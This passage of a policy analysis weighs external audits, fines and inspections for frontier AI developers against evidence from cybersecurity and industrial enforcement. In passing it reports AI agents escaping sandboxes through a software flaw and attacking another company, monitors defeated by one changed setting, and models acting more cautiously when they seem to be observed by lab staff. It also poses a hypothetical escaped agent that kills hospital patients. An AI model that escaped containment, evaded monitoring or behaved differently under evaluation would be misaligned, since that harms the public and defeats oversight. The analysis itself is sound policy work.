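None of these schemes assigns assessors at random or pays them from a central fund. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories, because an assessor needs months to learn how a company works and there may be only two or three assessors to choose from. A public body could still choose the assessor, appoint it for several years, and prevent the developer from dismissing it during that term.

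### Whether enough AI auditors exist

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects very few firms to qualify at first. Accounting firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for an auditor now.

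The shortage of assessors differs from CMMC's. Perhaps a dozen companies will need a frontier AI audit, compared with some 100,000 defence contractors. METR sent a small team to study Anthropic's speed-up, but that team addressed only one question. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. If that meant 20 people per company, a dozen companies would need 240. Britain's AI Security Institute built a technical staff of more than 100 within about two years, so 240 is within reach, but AI companies want to hire the same people.

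Auditors also need the right kind of access. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. The Illinois text provides only reasonably necessary materials, and lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read everything on its premises. An auditor under those rules could confirm that a test report exists, but might struggle to learn from the engineers whether the test was any good.

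Even with full access to a model, an auditor who tests it openly from inside the company may see somewhat safer behavior than customers get. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

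Working inside the company for months solves some of these problems but creates another. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Assessors can also depend on a company that doesn't pay them. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it relied on the company for permission to come back.

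Amodei's plan would let evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Some redaction is justified, since a published audit could help thieves or rivals, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that any right to redact defeats the purpose. The FRONTIER Act's approach is better because it would give the government the unredacted report on request and let officials challenge redactions they thought too broad. The six companies that promised the White House to hire external auditors have made no such commitment, and each will choose its own auditor.

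## What penalties and inspections change

An honest audit report can change nothing at a company unless someone else can penalize the company for the findings or force it to change. External enforcement has four parts. A public authority finds out about a failure (detection), establishes it well enough to satisfy a court or tribunal (proof), punishes the company (penalty) and makes sure it fixes the problem (correction).

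In the case of the machine shop that left a file server out of its security plan, an inspector has to find the server, show that it held government drawings, fine the shop, and return to check whether it has installed the missing updates. If the inspector doesn't return, the shop may pay the fine and leave the drawings exposed. The fine is needed too, because without it the shop loses nothing by waiting for an inspector to arrive before it spends any money.

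### When complying pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out the standard economics of deterrence. For a company that cares only about money, complying pays when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authority both detects and proves a violation, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a law requires a large AI developer to monitor the agents it uses internally. Monitoring would cost $5 million a year, and the fine for failing to do it is $1 million. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught in any year, the expected penalty is $100,000 a year, so ignoring the law saves it $4.9 million a year on average.

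| Case | Cost of complying | Chance of penalty | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| Inspectors catch every violation | $5 million | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| The fine is 3 per cent of a $20 billion revenue | $5 million | 10% | $600 million | $60 million | Yes |
| The law requires only a published report | $50,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Yes |
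| The law requires a month's delay, with the 3 per cent fine | $60 million | 10% | $600 million | $60 million | It breaks even |

A $1 million fine is enough to make this company publish a report. On its own, the fine can't make the company spend $5 million, however often inspectors visit, because even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine would cost it less.

The result changes if the regulator can also order a company to correct the problem. If inspectors arrive early enough in the year that a company they catch must still pay for the monitoring, breaking the law saves money only when the company isn't caught. Complying is then cheaper when (1 − p) × C < p × F. With the same $5 million cost and $1 million fine, the chance of getting caught must be above 83 per cent. A regulator with small fines can therefore still deter a company if it inspects almost constantly and can order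 corrections.

The formula leaves out several things that make companies more careful than it predicts. Customers may leave after a public penalty. A contractor can lose its government work, which may be worth far more than the fine. An executive who signs a false statement may face prosecution, and a prison sentence can't be passed on to shareholders. Many firms also obey the law because they think they should, without working out the odds.

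Fines can weaken that sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine.

### The False Claims Act and MORSECORP

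Contractors that overstate their cybersecurity scores can be liable under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. If a contract requires certain safeguards and the contractor bills for work knowing it lacks them, the bill itself can be a false claim.

Multiplying the damages makes up for frauds that nobody discovers. If a contractor gains as much as the government loses and must pay three times that amount when caught, fraud loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three.

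The Act also raises that chance by paying informers. A private person who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf, and the court keeps the complaint secret at first. If the case succeeds, that person receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, according to *Our Successes* by Whistleblower LLC, a law firm for such people. An employee who has seen the real test results can therefore do much of the detecting and proving, which would be slow and expensive for a visiting inspector.

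MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a near-perfect cybersecurity score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the government's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

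The company settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million and admitted the facts about the score. It also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the required security standard, and that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021. It had also lacked some safeguards whose absence could have let attackers seriously damage its network or steal defence information.

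The company's own head of security, Kevin Berich, brought the suit (Foley, *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*). He received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

The admitted facts don't establish whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. The company may have started with a mistake and made it worse by not acting on the consultant's figure. The consultant had the skill to find the right number but reported it only to the paying client, and the score had stood for about two years when Berich went to court. The company publicly corrected the score after the government started asking questions, which is reasonable evidence that the subpoena prompted the correction.

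The deterrence condition gives a rough estimate of how likely detection must be in this case. Holland & Knight estimated that a larger company would spend $543,400 in its first year of meeting the 110 requirements. With a $4.6 million penalty, that is less than the expected penalty for not complying if the chance of getting caught is above about 12 per cent. Later years of compliance would add to the cost and raise this threshold, while legal fees and lost contracts would lower it.

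The Act is limited as a general remedy because it covers only claims on government money, does not reach sincere mistakes, and depends on an insider who knows the truth and is willing to risk a career. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays such claims despite knowing that suppliers have broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency that tolerates violations for years may therefore weaken its case against the next violator.

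### New York's signed certificates

New York applies a similar idea to banks, insurers and other financial firms that its Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses. The department's cybersecurity rule took effect in March 2017, and since February 2018 each firm has had to certify every year that it complies.

JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that under the first version of the rule, a firm that had discovered any gap during the year could not certify compliance, even if the gap was trivial and the firm had closed it at once. An honest firm that had found a gap therefore had no suitable form to file, while a firm that had not looked for gaps could certify in good faith. Since the 2023 amendments, a firm either certifies "material" compliance or files an acknowledgment of noncompliance, which lists the sections it has not met and when it will meet them.

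The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the certificate of compliance. According to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*, the certificate must rest on documents that sufficiently demonstrate compliance, which the firm keeps for five years but does not submit. Under the amended text in NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), a material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours is a violation. When the department sets a penalty, it must consider, among other things, whether the firm acted deliberately, whether it gave false information, how well it cooperated and how much it can afford to pay.

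The department has penalised several firms whose certificates were wrong.

Residential Mortgage Services paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021 (Insurance Journal, *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules*, 2021). Its chief information security officer had certified compliance with New York's cybersecurity rules, but officials found during a routine examination that the company had not properly investigated or reported an incident that exposed private data, and had never carried out a comprehensive risk assessment (Jones Day, *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order*, 2021).

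First Unum and Paul Revere, two life insurers, had certified full compliance although they had not fully put in place multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. The law firm Linklaters' note *NYDFS to Covered Entities Take Your Annual Certifications Seriously* suggests that the New York Department of Financial Services might have forgiven some delay in installing it but would not tolerate the false certificate.

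Healthplex, which handles insurance claims, agreed to pay $2 million in August 2025. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* describes a compromised mailbox holding more than 100,000 emails, some with health information, and a web login that did not require a second proof of identity after the company moved to a new email system. The New York Department of Financial Services also alleged that several years of the company's certificates were improper.

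In each case the certificate made the violation easier to prove. A regulator only has to look at the login settings to show that a firm signed a false certificate about multi-factor login, but has to argue about what a careful firm would have done to show that its security was inadequate. The signature also identifies someone the regulator can ask what they checked before signing.

Detection is weaker. An examination uncovered the mortgage lender's case, but regulators often discover problems only after an attack. In August 2026 the department announced a $250,000 settlement with a money-transfer company whose problems came to light after a ransomware attack locked just over half its servers in September 2022, nearly four years earlier, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*,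 from the law firm Wiley, reports that eight car insurers together paid $19 million after intruders took customers' data from their online quotation tools. That is an average of about $2.4 million each, a modest amount for a large insurer.

### Studies of whether firms behave better

Settlements are evidence that an authority punishes some false statements. To learn whether enforcement makes firms behave better, researchers have to compare firms that faced it with similar firms that did not. The studies below concern pollution, workplace injuries and computer security, not AI.

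#### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, public trust in American chemical companies collapsed. Their trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association did not require outside verification. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled no one for falling short.

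King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then calculated how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and type of product.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the slower pace was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm but more confident that it had not helped.

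The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members' cuts sped up after 1989. Responsible Care may have put pressure on firms outside it, a benefit that a comparison of members with non-members would miss. Members might also have reported their early emissions more thoroughly, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Later research on the same programme is mixed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that joining reduced accidents. Companies have a stronger reason to prevent an explosion at their own plant than to prevent pollution that drifts away, which may be why self-regulation worked better for accidents. The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects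 of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the result does not support the idea that adding an auditor is enough.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which earlier research had judged a success. The federal nuclear regulator backed that body. The body twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded that effective programmes rely on an outside threat, such as government regulation, and on impartial checks, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

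#### Promises to self-police under the Clean Air Act

Some firms keep their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones improved after committing to find and report their own violations.

Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments to police themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record, where self-policing was most needed, were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing is a useful tool but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

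The main weakness is that firms chose whether to make the commitment, and inspectors chose which firms to watch. Short and Toffel controlled statistically for differences between firms, but a firm that expected to improve anyway might still have been more likely to sign up.

#### Safety inspections chosen at random

Inspectors usually visit places where they expect trouble, which makes inspected firms look worse than others. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random, which largely removes this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 firms the agency had picked at random with 409 similar firms it had not picked. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006.

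Injuries fell by 9.5 per cent after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent, relative to the comparison firms. Sales, employment, credit ratings and the firms' chances of survival did not detectably change. The drop in injuries is unlikely to be just the result of inspected firms discouraging workers from reporting them. Workers are most likely to keep quiet about minor injuries, which would lower the number of claims more than their total cost, but the cost fell further.

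*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the Department of Labor's review of the study, rates the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the agency's original list, so they built the comparison group themselves, and inspectors had some freedom to skip firms on the list. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a large bias unlikely.

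Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. It estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most.

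Two studies in different programmes point to an effect of roughly a tenth, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the problem unsolved. Neither study can separate the effect of the inspector's power to fine from that of the inspector's advice. A manager who learns that a machine lacks a guard may fit one for fear of a fine, or because nobody had noticed it was missing. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mostly among the factories that faced the harshest penalties, which suggests that inspection and punishment work better together.

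#### Computer security

Cybersecurity research offers evidence on legal pressure, though the studies here test disclosure laws and spending rather than inspections. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used differences in when American states adopted such laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 per cent. Having to tell customers about a breach gives a firm a reason to prevent one, but it also lets customers protect themselves, and the estimate combines both effects.

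Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures afterwards. The investment helped less when it was a response to outside pressure.

Neither study tests the effect of fines for false certificates, or whether an inspected network is harder to break into. These effects are harder to study than injuries because a firm may never discover that someone has copied its files, and a firm that looks harder after an inspection may report more break-ins than before. New York's experience is therefore good evidence that a regulator can catch and punish false certificates, but much weaker evidence that doing so has made the state's banks more secure.

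### The case against enforcement

Critics of enforcement would predict Kwon and Johnson's result. A firm that fears a penalty spends its money where an inspector will look. It may install the required login system, keep the documents on file for five years, and leave unfixed a serious weakness that the rule doesn't mention. Inspectors can reduce this box-ticking by testing systems instead of reading about them, for example by hiring people to try to break in. Testing requires scarcer skills than reading documents, and it finds only the weaknesses the testers think of.

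Preparing for an inspection costs a firm with 20 employees far more per person than it costs a bank. New York relaxes several parts of its rule for firms with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue or less than $15 million in assets. It still expects a certificate from most of them and no longer exempts them from the section on multi-factor login. Requiring multi-factor login of small firms is sensible, since it is cheap and attackers often enter a large company through a small supplier. The California inspections did not measurably harm the inspected firms, but a safety inspection probably costs a firm less than building and documenting a security programme.

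Regulators also make mistakes, and winning in court may not save the firm. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, after a file with details of about 9,300 patients was exposed on a file-sharing network. LabMD stopped operating the following year and blamed the case. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order as unenforceable because it required the company to make its security "reasonable" without specifying what it had to do or stop doing.

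Fining compliant firms by mistake is unfair and also weakens deterrence. If a firm that breaks the rule has a 10 per cent chance of paying a $1 million fine, and a firm that complies has a 4 per cent chance of paying it by mistake, complying lowers the expected penalty by $60,000, instead of the $100,000 it would be if compliant firms were never fined. Demanding stronger proof protects innocent firms but also lets more guilty ones escape. Specific rules ease that trade-off because violations are easier to prove.

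#### Concealment and safe harbours

Fear of penalties can also make firms hide what regulators most need to know. Suppose a company discovers a break-in. If it reports this, the regulator will fine it $2 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator finds out and fines it $5 million, for an expected cost of $1 million. Keeping quiet saves the company an expected $1 million, and doubling both fines would raise that saving to $2 million.

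In 2016, hackers took data on some 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not tell the agency. The public learned of the breach a year later, when Uber had a new chief executive. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, the former security chief, of obstructing the investigation, and a judge later sentenced him to probation. Prosecutors showed that an executive can be held personally responsible for hiding a breach, but some security officers concluded that the job itself put them at risk of a criminal conviction.

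A safe harbour addresses this by reducing or removing the penalty for firms that report promptly. In the example, cutting the fine for a reported break-in to $900,000 would make reporting slightly cheaper than silence. The company would still have most of its reason to prevent break-ins, because the expected cost of a break-in would fall only from $1 million to $900,000. Full immunity would remove that reason, so a partial discount is usually better.

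The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a programme like this since 1995. A company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that came forward later improved their compliance, although companies that meant to improve may have been the most willing to report.

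Congress added a narrower protection for cybersecurity in 2022, in a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely from such a report. They can still investigate through other channels, so reporting an incident before regulators discover it doesn't remove a company's liability.

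A firm that files New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance gets no immunity and reveals its failings to its regulator. But the filing gives an honest executive a truthful statement to sign. MORSECORP could have corrected its score in July 2022 without any special protection, though it would have risked losing business. Whether a safe harbour would have persuaded it to do so depends on how likely it thought its own head of security was to go to court.

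## Whether the cybersecurity evidence applies to AI

The argument from cybersecurity to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In cybersecurity, firms that knew their own systems best still misreported how secure they were.
2. The causes were incentives and mistakes, not ignorance of the rules.
3. The same causes operate in frontier AI.
4. So frontier AI needs external enforcement.

The record supports premise 1. Auditors found deficiencies at all nine defence contractors they examined, and New York has penalised firms whose executives certified security that the firms did not have. Neither group is a random sample, so the record does not show precisely how common misreporting is. The words "knew best" also need qualifying, because MORSECORP had better access to its own network than anyone else but needed a consultant to work out its real score. The record does establish that a firm's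 signature is not enough evidence that its systems are secure.

Premise 2 is partly false. The Defense Department did not always mark its controlled documents, so some contractors did not know that the rule applied to a particular file. Others knew the rule well. This matters because penalties do little to improve compliance at a firm that does not know its duties, but most of the evidence does not show whether violations came from ignorance, mistakes or concealment.

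There is evidence of both mistakes and bad incentives in AI. Anthropic did not notice an eleven-month gap in one of its filters and, if the newspaper account is right, OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of better monitoring.

But the incentive may instead affect how AI developers word their commitments. Defence contractors misreported their compliance with a standard that somebody else had written. AI developers write their own, so a developer that wants to avoid a commitment can word it loosely and then report its compliance truthfully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a slightly different version of the scoring described earlier, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. In the developers' favour, several disclosed their agents' break-ins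 themselves, while MORSECORP left a false score in place for almost a year after learning the real one.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that outside enforcement improves what firms do by enough to justify its cost. Random safety inspections cut workplace injuries by about a tenth, but nobody has shown that penalties for false certificates make a network harder to break into. The cybersecurity record is therefore strong evidence against relying on developers' own assurances, but much weaker evidence that a regulator would make AI safer.

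### How the two fields differ

#### No agreed list of controls

Defence contractors certify against 110 written requirements, and an assessor can check, for example, whether a login requires a second proof of identity. Frontier AI has no comparable list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. The lack of such a list counts equally against copying CMMC and against self-certification, because a certificate of either kind means little if nobody has agreed on what it certifies.

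Auditors can check some claims without a standard list of practices, such as a company's claim that it monitors all its internal agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Rivals' practices can also serve as a rough standard, since most companies could greatly improve their frameworks by copying the best of what others already do. A regulator could reasonably ask a company why it lacks a precaution that a competitor already takes.

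#### A handful of firms

The American defence industry has about 200,000 companies, whereas perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier models. The European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be far too few to oversee the defence contractors, but it comes to three people for each of a dozen developers. Inspectors could work inside the AI companies permanently, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks.

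Capture is easier for the same reason, particularly if an inspector who spends years at one company hopes to work there. Other industries have rules to limit this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant within seven years. But there are so few AI companies that an inspector who rotates will soon have inspected all of them, and will know secrets that each wants to keep from the others.

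The small number of AI developers also makes it harder to learn whether enforcement works. The Gujarat researchers could compare hundreds of factories under two sets of rules, but a dozen developers are too few for an experiment like that.

#### Harms that may come only once

A company that suffers a data breach can fix the flaw, and other companies can learn from it. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI may not allow this gradual learning, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because models might hide dangerous abilities from the people testing them. If they are right, penalties do less good in AI than in cybersecurity, since a fine comes after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Checks before the harm would be more valuable, but regulators would have less experience to draw on when deciding which checks to require.

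Near misses can supply some of that experience. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on aviation, where investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator, and reporting an incident is kept separate from liability for it. The first attempt at a similar investigation in AI was limited. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

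#### Models that change between assessments

A CMMC certificate lasts three years, which is already a long time for a computer network. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Illinois will require an audit once a year and allow 30 days to publish the report. If a developer updated its internal agents every two weeks, a report published at the deadline would describe agents the developer had already replaced twice, and the agents would go through 26 versions between audits.

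Repeating a test doesn't fully solve this. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies that use AI, warns that the same evaluation can give different scores on different days even if nobody has changed the system. An assessor who sees a lower score has to work out whether the model got worse or the result is noise.

This difference is developers' best argument for doing much of the daily checking themselves, because their staff are there when the changes happen. It is also the main reason Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work inside the companies continuously.

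#### Secret evidence

A cybersecurity assessor can report that a contractor doesn't require a second proof of identity at login without revealing much. In AI, the evidence itself can be dangerous. A transcript proving that a model helps with biological weapons may include the dangerous information the model provided. Other evidence would be useful to competitors.

The Illinois General Assembly's law lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. But state officials receive the redacted report, so they would have trouble telling whether a redaction protects sensitive information or hides something embarrassing.

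Secrecy strengthens the case for relying on inspectors with full access rather than on public scrutiny. Lawyers in patent disputes read a rival company's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions and propose that evaluators state publicly whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Companies may still fear that a court will order them to hand over a candid report, as one ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach.

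#### Contracts as a lever

The Defense Department can refuse to buy from a contractor, which may threaten the contractor's whole business. Most of an AI developer's customers are private, so few regulators have as much power over it. The European Commission is the main exception, because since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Other governments could gain some of the Defense Department's leverage by buying only from developers that accept audits, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

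This difference weakens the analogy less than one might expect, because leverage is useful only to a government that is willing to find out when to use it. The Defense Department had leverage throughout the years when it did not check contractors' claims, and in July 2026 it chose to stop requiring outside assessments.

### New ways of checking

Much of the evidence from cybersecurity concerns checks done by people who read documents and visit offices. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a review of methods for checking AI systems, found that these methods also still rely mostly on documents and checklists, while cybersecurity has tools that track a network's condition continuously. If checking becomes faster or cheaper, some of the lessons about its cost may no longer hold.

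#### Continuous monitoring

"Continuous" checking covers several activities that establish different things. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates four of them. For a developer that monitors its internal agents, they might look like this:

- In a calendar review, somebody asks every few months whether the monitoring policy still makes sense.
- Continuous monitoring tracks measurements such as the share of agents' actions that the company records.
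- In a scheduled challenge, a tester deliberately makes an agent misbehave to see whether the monitor notices.
- An event such as a new model or an incident triggers a reassessment of earlier conclusions.

The challenge is the easiest to neglect, and METR's work shows why it matters. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. An outsider reading the monitor's reports might have been reassured by many days without an alarm. *R-BED* presents the benefit of its scheme for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

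#### AI tools that do audit work

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes using AI models to score a system's compliance from its everyday output. Someone lists the criteria and gives each a weight and a minimum score. The minimums matter because a high average can hide a failure on one criterion. A system that scores perfectly on nine of ten equally weighted criteria and zero on the tenth still averages 90 per cent, even if the tenth criterion is that it does not break into other people's computers.

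Such tools could make large audits affordable, but people would still have to check the results. Suppose a company has a million records of its agents' work, and 100 of them show serious misconduct. An AI reviewer catches 99 per cent of the bad records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. Auditors would then have to read about 10,100 flagged records instead of a million, but only 99 of those would show serious misconduct.

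Real tools may do worse. The investigators at OpenAI had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. An auditor who uses the developer's own model may also be less independent, because that model may share the blind spots of the systems it is checking or have learned during training to favour the developer. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk.

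#### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof can establish that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for the core of an operating system in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Their proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly. With AI models, such proofs now take much less work to write.

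The incidents of 2026 show where proofs could help. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a flaw in the software of their sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing them. A proof that this software blocked every unapproved connection might have ruled out the flaw. In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, staff had misconfigured the test environment. Correct software will still connect a model to the internet if somebody configures it to, unless the proof also covers the settings. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, because nobody knows how to specify "harmless" precisely.

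#### Attestation by hardware

Some computer chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly which program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this lets a distant verifier confirm that nobody modified the program, even though the verifier can't inspect the machine. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests:

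1. The developer loads its model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the test. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The chip runs the test and signs a record of the model, the test and the result.
3. The signed result goes into a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

Such a signature would stop a developer from inventing a score or quietly swapping the model after the test. That would be a real improvement, because the AI providers Ansari examined publish evaluation results without one, and outsiders have to rely on their honesty. But the signature would not show that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could, and it would cover only the models the developer submits.

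Attestation also requires trusting somebody. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its strength depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved programs and the chip maker. Ansari expects attestation to be practical within two or three years, but rates it as "blocked" where companies regulate themselves and no independent body verifies the signatures. An industry association with accredited laboratories could verify them instead of a government.

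### When a developer follows a weak framework exactly

Suppose a developer's published framework contains two promises. Before each public release, the company will give the model 40 hacking tasks and hold it back if it solves more than 30. The company will also monitor the AI agents it uses internally "where appropriate". A new model solves 22 tasks, and managers decide that agents doing routine software testing don't need monitoring. One of those agents then gets out of its sandbox and disables a hospital group's computers, and two patients die, even though the company has kept both promises.

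Frameworks this weak are realistic. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most scored near zero on plans for finding risks the company had not already thought of.

| Check | Would it have found the weakness beforehand? | Could it have made the company fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | No | No |
| Compliance audit | Probably not | No |
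| Adequacy review | Probably, with access to the company's systems | Only if someone with authority acted on it |
| Regulator's order | Only if someone had told the regulator | Yes, where the law gives it that power |

The company's self-certification would be true, since SB 53 sets no minimum for how well a framework must handle a risk. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban might apply to a company that boasted about its monitoring, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and state officials would learn of the attack only after the patients had died.

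A compliance auditor in Illinois would confirm that the company ran the 40 tasks and reported the score correctly. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the decision about monitoring to the managers, but the law does require the framework to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively internally. The auditor could therefore report that no such review had taken place, but would not have to judge whether the managers' decision was right. An unusually candid auditor might mention the unmonitored agents anyway, but the company would not have to respond.

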